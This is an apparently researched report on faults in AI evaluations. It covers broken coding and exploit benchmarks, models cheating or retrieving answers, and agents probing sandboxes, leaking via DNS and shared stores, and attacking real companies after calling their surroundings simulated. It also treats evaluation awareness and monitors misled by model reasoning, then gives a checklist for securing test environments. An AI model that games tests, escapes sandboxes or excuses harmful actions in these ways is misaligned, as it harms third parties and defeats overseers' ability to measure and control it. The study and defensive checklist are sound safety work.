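Other features of the test held scores down. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks within the two-hour limit and kept solving more in runs of up to six hours. All the models and runs together solved 239 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7, while its predecessor solved 15, and it often stopped early after judging that nobody could exploit the flaw. Some of those judgements were probably right, but a sensible decision to stop scores the same as a failure of skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, which is weak evidence of whether it could have solved them.

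Impossible tasks also seem to have affected the models' conduct. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. OpenAI concludes that these tasks were a significant factor in leading the models to probe their sandbox. Time may explain part of the connection, because an agent can stop once it solves its task but keeps working on an impossible one. OpenAI also found that agents given more time were more likely to join the board. Giving a model more time can help correct a score that is too low, but it also gives the model longer to look for a way around the task.

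### Coding tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI found similar faults in two coding benchmarks it had recommended. Both build on SWE-bench, in which a model gets the code of a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. Automated tests then check whether the fix works.

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed tasks. OpenAI wrote that it had to examine evaluations themselves to avoid underestimating or overestimating models in important risk categories. In February 2026, it stopped using the set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. The website Useful Machines reports that faulty tasks were the other reason. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve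 consistently and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working fixes.

That percentage applies only to problems a model had already struggled with, where such faults are most likely. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because few working tasks remained unsolved.

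OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but within five months it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to the news site NeuronFeed, this refers to the 731 public tasks, so about 220 are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, which covers only tasks a model failed, this figure covers the whole public set.

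The audit sorted the faults into four categories, including overly strict tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some tasks were too vague or misleading, and traces the problems to the tasks' origin in real software projects. A test written for one specific fix may check details that the task description doesn't mention.

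These benchmarks matter for safety because OpenAI tracks autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A model that can do this work alone might also help develop stronger models faster. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. For example, a test that rejects working fixes could make a model appear below a risk threshold it has already crossed.

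### Answers within reach

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from failures, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject good work. To find passes that a model didn't earn, testers have to examine successes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, did this for SWE-bench Pro by building an agent to read the records of the runs. In 63% of the successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the web or the project's stored history instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

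Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but closing off the sources lowered the model's score by only 14. It could apparently have solved most of those problems without copying.

Some of the remaining successes may come from memory, which a sealed environment can't prevent. The reduced score is still slightly above 70%, which should be the maximum if honest solutions fail on 30% of the tasks. Either some of the broken tasks are still passable or the model had seen their solutions. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its own coding model, but it reported a similar drop for that model.

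A lenient grader can also raise scores. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues gave credit only if the model captured the flag and a second AI system judged that it had used the specified flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but earned credit for 157, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 but earned credit for 120. Mythos Preview's lead was 16 tasks by flags captured and 37 by credit earned.

The extra flags may still be real successes, because in many of these runs the model had found and exploited a different flaw. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability. The flag count may therefore be better evidence of whether a model can attack real software, while the stricter count measures whether it can exploit a given flaw.

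The judges can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared two of them with human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts every time, and the other wrongly accepted two attacks that each used an unrelated flaw. Only the second judge marked Mythos Preview's runs, so Mythos Preview's score of 157 may be slightly too high.

OpenAI's set-up did not include this second check. In July, agents worked out how the environment generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any task without an attack. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting those flags. Instead, they looked for ways to fool a judge, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that OpenAI was using one. If they had known there was no judge, OpenAI might have received a perfect score that gave no evidence about its models' ability to exploit software.

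### How to score a run in which the model cheated

When a model takes a shortcut, testers often can't tell whether it could have solved the task without one. In June 2026, this kept METR (2026) from reliably measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

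METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR believes its prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

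The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well on these tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat |
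| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | The shortcut shows the same ability as an honest solution |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which underestimates a model's ability whenever the model cheats on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success usually overestimates ability, because finding a hidden answer takes different skills from completing a long programming project.

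Discarding the runs avoids bias only if the model is about as likely to cheat on tasks it can solve as on those it can't. It also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The two higher estimates are several times longer than any task in the suite, so they are extrapolations.

Cursor ran the test again with the answers sealed off, so its figures allow a rough comparison of the three methods. If it had marked every retrieved fix as a failure, the original score of 87.1% would have dropped to about 32%. Discarding those runs would have given about 71%, close to the 73.0% the model scored in the sealed environment. This match may not hold for METR's tasks, because a model may copy an available fix for convenience but attack the hidden tests partway through a long task when it is stuck.

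According to Transformer, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

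That was a reasonable fallback, but it means the safety conclusion depends on tests METR did not run and on the assumption that the new model was not far ahead of the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions because of the review.

### How often models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, measures how common such attempts are in the institute's own capture-the-flag tasks. AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each run and flag any action that was out of scope or against the rules. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss attempts.

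All five models in the study tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and infers that the details of its training have a large influence.

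These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. If all of GPT-5.4's flagged attempts had succeeded, and the model would otherwise have failed each time, its raw score would have been 14.1 percentage points too high. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results. This gives stronger assurance than an automated check alone, though the monitor and the reviewers could both have missed the same cheating.

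Asking the model is a poor substitute for such a review. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

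AISI accidentally misconfigured one evaluation so that the task was impossible. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. A single case can't establish that the broken task caused the behaviour, but this one resembles what happened in ExploitGym.

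### How faulty tasks can teach a model to probe

Broken tasks can have a more lasting effect in training, because training changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If a task can't be solved the intended way and the grader checks only the result, the model can earn a reward only by using a workaround.

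OpenAI found cases of this when it investigated how its models came to attack Hugging Face. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the original program and copied it. In both cases, the agent received a reward for going beyond the limits of the task.

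A missing file also preceded the agents' first message board. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a request in the shared package store. Other agents later found notes like this one and began exchanging information. OpenAI thinks the habit came partly from training with an official collaboration tool, not only from faulty tasks.

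When OpenAI searched the models' past reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in version histories. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

OpenAI can't solve the problem by penalising every unexpected solution. It points out that an intelligent agent should sometimes find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which solutions to penalise.

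The increase in probing is consistent with rewards having taught the models to probe, but it doesn't show how much the faulty tasks contributed. Models also become more capable during training, and a more capable model may find more openings even if it doesn't look for them more often. Training the same model on repaired tasks would help separate these effects, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

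## What happens to a test of behaviour when the model misjudges whether its surroundings are real?

How a model behaves in a propensity evaluation depends partly on whether it judges its surroundings to be real. Publishing a malicious package is legitimate in an exercise with a fake package registry, but on the real registry it is an attack on strangers. If a model publishes one during a test, the testers need to know whether it believed the registry was real before they can say how it would behave in ordinary use.

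Let q be the share of runs in which a model thinks its surroundings are artificial, a its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and r its rate in the runs it takes for real. The overall rate is

q × a + (1 − q) × r.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model thinks its surroundings are artificial in 90% of test runs and 10% of real jobs. If it acts harmfully in 40% of the cases it thinks are artificial and 2% of the others, its rate of harmful action is 36.2% in tests and 5.8% in real use. But a model may instead behave better when it suspects a test. If it acts harmfully in 1% of the cases it thinks are artificial and 10% of the others, the rate is 1.9% in tests and 9.1% in real use.

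Researchers at AISI distinguish simulation awareness, a model's view that its surroundings aren't real, from evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Simulation awareness can make harmful actions seem acceptable to the model, whereas evaluation awareness tends to make it more careful. Not all researchers separate the two. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count remarks about a simulated environment as evaluation awareness, but *Trilemma* (2026) puts them in their own category. Published rates of "awareness" are therefore hard to compare.

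### What makes an environment look real or fake

In the prompt for Irregular's exercises, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so any website they reached seemed to be part of the simulation.

The models also looked for technical clues, and often misread them. The websites' security certificates, which confirm a site's identity, were genuine, but Mythos 5 didn't recognise the authorities that had issued them and took this as a sign of fakery. It also took the correct system date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The internal research model noticed that a well-known public storage location was missing and that some replies came back implausibly fast. It treated both as evidence of a replica, even though it had matched one certificate authority to its genuine public fingerprint.

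Anthropic suspects that training contributes to such mistakes. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may lean towards assuming it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In some of these episodes, a flaw in the task had made the intended solution unavailable.

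Designers of simulated tests have the opposite problem, because small flaws give the simulation away. In *Trilemma*, models mostly noticed that the clock moved forward only when they used a tool. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes another simulation, whose developers replaced unrealistic dates and names and corrected the clock. The agents then stopped calling the environment a simulation in their written reports, but their reasoning showed that they were less convinced than the reports suggested, so testers who read only the reports would have overestimated how convincing the simulation was.

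### How the three Claude models read the evidence

The three models in Anthropic's July account reached different conclusions about similar surroundings. Anthropic later edited the evidence or instructions and reran the models from chosen points in their transcripts to find out what would have changed their behaviour.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did | What stopped it in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
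| Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | Continued its attack | A clear statement that access was prohibited |
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Continued its attack | A clear statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, until it recognised a real company | Stopped | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |

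Asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also wrongly said that it had authorisation. Its main reasons for thinking so were that it could reach the company from the exercise network and that the names matched. In the reruns, it scanned the site, tried to get around its login or changed data in 21% of cases. The rate was 17% when a registration record showed that the business was long established, and 2% when a banner stated that access was not permitted.

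While trying to register with PyPI, Mythos 5 noted that the site's bot protection looked like the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that a real upload would be an attack and unacceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Across the run, it clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

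Mythos 5 was also inconsistent about the risk of harm. When Anthropic inserted questions shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems up to about 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

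Reminders of the task's scope helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed it. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two models. A rule given at the start of a run of more than a thousand actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

The internal research model tried hardest to find out where it was, but it too favoured the convenient answer that the system wasn't real. It described 31% of the evidence it gathered while deciding as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model described 66% that way. The model stopped when it recognised a real company, which in July looked like the most encouraging result of the three. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases.

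Despite that low figure, the model could still have stopped eventually. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If the model tends to repeat its earlier decision, it could have continued for much longer.

### A fault in the harness or in the models?

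Anthropic had a reasonable argument for its July view that the incidents were closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had instructions to attack, false information about the network and an open path to the internet, and they pursued only the assigned task. Similarly, a person who damages real property after their employer told them it was a stage set may not have bad intentions.

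The argument's weak point was the evidence for what the models believed. The Record noted that Anthropic's reconstruction relied partly on the models' own commentary, although Anthropic's earlier research had found that reasoning models often hide their actual reasoning. The argument also fits Opus 4.7 poorly, since that model knew the company was real.

If a false belief caused Mythos 5's behaviour, correcting the belief should have changed it. The reruns tested this by adding stronger evidence of a real system when the model was about to commit to its plan. The model then wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated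 way to upload in 22% of cases. Its stated belief seems to have been partly an excuse for continuing.

AISI found much the same in its own incident, the attempted attack on an open-source project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from which the model resumed its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. With about four of these pieces added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

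Testing different models in the same situation is another way to separate the two causes. When Anthropic put other models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. So the situation did not force the attack. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the corresponding point in the internal research model's run, which shows how much a judgement about a model can depend on the test situation.

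Anthropic has also found that training may have contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that lacked some early environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. When it trained an earlier checkpoint with more such environments, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

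These experiments have limits. The reruns start from transcripts in which the model is already misbehaving, and an AI model generates the replies that would come from the outside world. The wording of the questions affected the answers, and Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of them. Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 for signs of unspoken doubt, but considers those results inconclusive on their own.

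The attacks involved both the harness and the models' alignment, because they needed an open connection and a model willing to go through with them. The harness failure explains why the models could reach real companies, but the behaviour is still a finding about the models, especially Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that misconduct is harder to interpret when a model says its environment is simulated, but they advise evaluators to still count the misconduct as important evidence. That seems right, because some models also say this when the environment is real.

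The incidents don't support a ranking of the models, however. Anthropic warned in July that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison, though it thought the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better. Its later simulation of the exercise, with 150 runs, allows a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of its runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. But the older Opus 4.7 did so in only 22%, so newer models are not consistently better. The absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct.

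A model's false account of its surroundings can also mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested one that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, instructions and replies, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

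### When a model behaves better because it notices the test

Good results can be misleading when a model suspects that it is being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in AISI's replays, unlike the six other models whose results Järviniemi and colleagues report. They think part of the improvement may come from the model being more aware that it could be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

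Evaluation awareness can grow without anyone training for it. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of a stage in o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers ran tests of misconduct from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. The model remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test in 2% of samples at the start of this stage and 20.6% by the end. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply begun to call everything an alignment test.

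OpenAI had earlier found that such remarks affected how often the finished o3 misbehaved. But noticing a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour. During the training stage that OpenAI analysed, misconduct stayed about as common or became more common in many test situations. A model may recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly that it will earn a reward for obeying harmful instructions.

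Finished models are harder to interpret. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, it reasoned about oversight or rewards in 54.9% of samples at the end of this training stage, while the released o3 did so in 2.7%. The rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model has become better behaved or has learned not to write such reasoning down.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models with publicly available weights, varying how the prompt described the situation. Another AI model judged the answers. With no description of the situation, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. This fell to 12.2% when they were told the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical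 barely changed the average, but it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

These results support distinguishing the two kinds of awareness, since a warning about a grader and a statement that the situation was real both made the models more cautious. However, the models were small and answered single requests instead of working through long tasks with tools, so the size of the effect may differ in systems such as Mythos 5.

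Testers also can't assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal distinguishing test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six open-weight models it examined, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The signal also matched the models' written remarks poorly from prompt to prompt. Some of the signal may reflect prompt format, because Nayan and colleagues found that several models which seemed good at detecting tests were mainly recognising the usual layout of a benchmark.

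It is also unclear how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour outside chat. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it still followed the operator's instruction to pour.

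### What malware analysts would do

Computer security has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Analysts run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do, but some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents have the same weakness. The argument requires only that an agent can observe the conditions of its test and may act on what it sees. The paper doesn't claim that agents are malware or have hidden goals.

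They propose several countermeasures but report no trials or costs. Other research has partly tested some of them, and the costs can be roughly estimated.

Testers should run the same tasks in several versions of the harness, with different tools, logging and response times, and report the worst result. Ten versions need about ten times as many runs, plus the work of building and checking each one. The worst result is partly due to chance. If a model's true rate of misconduct is 5% in all ten versions and each gets 20 runs, there is about a 54% chance that at least one version will show 15% or more. Testers should therefore repeat the worst version before relying on its result.

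Researchers have varied the harness, though generally to study its effects and not to set a worst-case score, as in OpenAI's comparison of its research and commercial set-ups. In *RT-Safe* (2026), models moved through a simulated world that either froze while they were thinking or kept going. All eight models had more collisions when it kept going, mostly because something ran into them while they were thinking. Testing with only one harness would have hidden this difference, which need not have involved evaluation awareness.

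In a shadow execution, the agent works with realistic services, but actions that can't be undone either need approval or have no effect. For Mythos 5, this could have meant a package registry that accepted its upload without making it public. Developers have to build such a substitute for every service the agent might use, and keep it convincing over thousands of actions. AISI and Anthropic have partly tested this approach in experiments with simulated replies, and AISI's decision to exclude Astra suggests that a strong model can still tell simulated replies from real ones.

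More realistic exercises also make it harder for a model to recognise a real target, because looking real becomes weaker evidence of being real. Mythos 5 had already learned to explain such evidence away. Realistic tests therefore work better if the model also has explicit limits that apply whether or not its surroundings are real.

Aonzo and colleagues also want testers to treat it as a warning sign when an agent examines its environment, for example by repeatedly checking the time or system properties. Anthropic now has monitors that stop a run when a model probes its sandbox. In cybersecurity tests, however, exploring the environment is part of the task, so false alarms are likely. It was also more responsible for the internal research model to try to find out whether the internet was real than for Mythos 5 to run no systematic check. A rule that stops every such inquiry could discourage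 a model from checking whether it might hurt somebody.

The last proposal is to repeat tests at unpredictable times after a model's release, so that deployment doesn't reliably signal the end of testing. Developers would have to keep paying for tests and fit them into ordinary work without disturbing customers or exposing their data. OpenAI's search of deployment traffic for reasoning about oversight is similar, but it observes the model without testing it. Reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. At that rate, developers would have to read roughly 10,000 conversations to find one case, whereas an unannounced test could create the situation they want to study.

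## How can the environment be checked before a test is run?

Testers could have found several of the faults behind the 2026 incidents before any model started work. The seven steps below draw on measures that Irregular, AISI and OpenAI announced after the incidents, and on the kind of controls experimenters use in other fields.

Experimenters use positive and negative controls. A positive control should produce a success or an alarm, as when testers run a known solution to the task. If the known solution fails, a model's failure on the same task is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A negative control should produce a failure or no alarm, as when testers run an agent that does nothing. If that agent earns points, the grader is giving credit for something other than skill. Both controls can reveal a fault that affects every run, which running the model more times would not reveal.

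### 1. A specification that both sides sign

The laboratory and the contractor first write down how they expect the environment to behave, so that neither relies on its own usual practice. Each entry should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. "No internet access" is too vague, because it could mean the model's own container, the whole exercise network or only the web. A better entry is "No machine or account in the exercise, including the targets, can send anything to a public address, whether directly, by name lookup or through a shared service." The prompt, grader, time limit, safeguards and logs need similar entries, each with the name of the person who will check it.

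The record also needs to list any deliberate openings in the test environment, such as internet access, with the reason for each and the models it covers. If AISI's approval of internet access had expired whenever a stronger model was introduced, the institute would have had to reconsider the risk before its July runs.

Such a document can use the terms in AISI's sandboxing guidance of August 2025, which comes with three plugins for Inspect, AISI's testing framework. AISI recommends Docker Compose for getting started with several containers, Kubernetes for more complex environments, and Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. A written protocol helps users choose a level of isolation for tools, host and network. AISI intends technical leads and the senior people responsible for the risk to use it to decide together, case by case. AISI says it has helped METR,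 Apollo Research and the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the plugins.

The guidance did not prevent AISI's own incident almost a year later. It recommends fitting the sandbox to the evaluation, but AISI's cyber ranges still had internet access by default. AISI now adds that evaluators should assume a capable model may go beyond its assigned task, and that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect the boundary.

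This step is complete when both sides have signed the same version of the document and recorded digital fingerprints of the machine images, network rules, prompt and grader. It can't detect an environment that differs from the document, or a bad judgement that both sides share.

### 2. Outbound traffic blocked by default, and a test of every route

The network should block all outgoing traffic except what the specification lists. Similar precautions date back to at least 2021, when *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* described a sandbox for running programs written by an early OpenAI coding model. The sandbox's firewall blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment.

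Testers then have to confirm that the block works. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 small Python tests that imitate what malicious code might try. They cover reading system information, changing files, contacting the outside world and damaging the machine. For the riskier actions, the tests only check whether the action would be possible. Eight of the tests cover outside contact, including web requests, name lookup, remote login, email and cloud storage.

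Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for assessing AI systems that blocks almost all network traffic from untrusted code. All the attempts at outside contact failed on Dyff, but they all succeeded when the researchers ran the same tests on a research laptop. The laptop run served as a positive control, showing that the tests could detect an open connection. SandboxEval records "denied" whenever a test does not return the expected result, so without the laptop run, a test that failed because of a programming error would look the same as a blocked connection.

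Name lookup needs particular care because, even when contact with outside DNS servers is blocked, the environment's own DNS service may pass queries on to the internet, as OpenAI's did in September. The agent's first test queries in that incident timed out. According to Business Standard, it then raised its script's timeout from 6 seconds to 19 and received an answer. A tester whose probe timed out after 6 seconds would have recorded the route as closed.

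OpenAI made a similar mistake when reviewing its alerts. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company found other cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS. When an agent did not get the information it requested, reviewers sometimes took this as a sign that it had not reached outside the isolated environment, although its requests had left it.

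Testers can avoid both mistakes by setting up their own server and domain name on the internet, sending probes from the sandbox, and checking whether anything arrives. They check at the receiving end because a request can carry information out even if it gets no reply.

If the environment has a web proxy, testers should send it both permitted and forbidden requests. If it has a package store, they can request an ordinary web page and a package that exists only on their outside server. They should also leave a file in the store from one sandbox and look for it from another. At OpenAI, that last check would have revealed the file sharing that made the agents' message board possible, even if nobody knew of a software flaw. OpenAI says the first file an agent is known to have written to its store dates from 20 April, about five weeks before agents reached the internet through the store. Other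 shared services, such as a common log or storage area, need the same check.

The network passes if no probe sent from any machine, account or route in the exercise arrives, and the same probes all arrive when testers send them from a connected computer. An unclear result should count as a failure until somebody explains it. These checks don't rule out an unknown flaw in a permitted service, like those in OpenAI's package store.

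A sealed network can also reveal more than testers intend. On Dyff, SandboxEval found keys, network addresses and other sensitive values in settings that untrusted code could read, which prompted a review of the configuration. In the experiment where an agent identified AISI, the institute had initially blocked all external access except internal proxies to language models. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and reconstructed part of its cloud system and a timeline of its research. Testers should check what the sandbox exposes and remove any password or key that the task does not need.

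### 3. A reference solution

Next, testers run a known solution to show that the task can be solved. The solution should start where the model will start, use the model's tools and harness, and follow the intended route. The task passes this check if the solution gets the flag and the grader gives it full credit.

Testers should run the solution twice, once at the start and once just before the longest permitted test would end. The second check would reveal a target that shuts down early. They should also try the command for giving up, which failed in Anthropic's January run.

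AISI now plans to add checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. Both checks are necessary because a scripted solution runs without using the prompt, so it would not have exposed the misleading prompt in AISI's July runs. Someone who has not seen the solution should therefore read the prompt and explain what it permits.

A reference solution may also pass a grader that is too strict, like the coding tests that accepted only one way of writing a fix. Testers therefore need at least one more solution, written by someone who has not seen the reference solution.

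Some hard tasks, including many in ExploitGym, have no reference solution. Testers can still use them to look for new capabilities, but should mark them as unproven and report them separately. Running a reference solution doesn't reveal shortcuts or leaked answers, because the script follows only the intended route.

### 4. An agent that does nothing

An agent that makes no tool calls and submits an empty answer should score zero. If it scores higher, the grader may be giving credit by default or reading a result that an earlier run left behind. Testers can add an agent that submits a random string and one that submits a plausible but wrong answer, since some graders reject an empty answer and accept anything else. The environment passes this check if all three agents score zero.

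In a test of conduct, a control agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so it gets a perfect safety score even if the grader is sound. Testers should report that score as a baseline, along with how much of the task each model completed, because a model that can't operate its tools may otherwise look especially well behaved.

Running the idle agent also tests the monitor, which should stay silent. An alarm during an idle run suggests that background traffic is triggering the monitor, and staff may learn to ignore it if false alarms are frequent. An idle run will not reveal a grader that rewards active cheating, such as submitting a flag the agent found in a log.

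### 5. A planted harmless event

To check that the monitor works, testers stage an event that it should detect, such as a request to their own outside server or an attempt to open a marked file that no honest solution needs. If the network would block the request, they open a route for it and close the route before the test. The monitor passes if an alert reaches the person on duty within the agreed time and that person or the system stops the run. In OpenAI's September run, the alert came quickly but the automatic stop failed, which is why the check needs to include the stop.

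One detected event shows that the monitor is on, but says little about how often it works. If it catches all of k planted events, the upper limit on the share of such events that it misses, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

Testers can check a monitor by planting events that it should detect. If it catches all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 95% after one event, 26% after ten and 9.5% after thirty. These figures assume that the monitor misses events independently and that the planted events resemble real ones, so testers should vary the events they plant.

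Some planted events should also come with an innocent explanation, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. A script that makes a forbidden request without any reasoning does not test for this weakness. Testers could add a written record in which the agent claims the target is simulated.

A test of conduct can also have a positive control. OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy targets to learn whether a model would attack nearby security systems instead of solving its task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol's result makes Astra's zero more informative, because it shows that a model would try to reach the decoys and that the test could detect the attempt. It does not rule out that Astra recognised them as decoys.

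Somebody has to attack the monitor itself to test whether it keeps working when an agent interferes with it, because planted events can't show this.

### 6. A check of fictional names

Testers should look up every invented name in the exercise, including the names of companies, people, products, websites and software packages. If a name belongs to someone real, a model that gets online may treat them as a target. Irregular says it typically checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company or website, but its initial review missed one that did.

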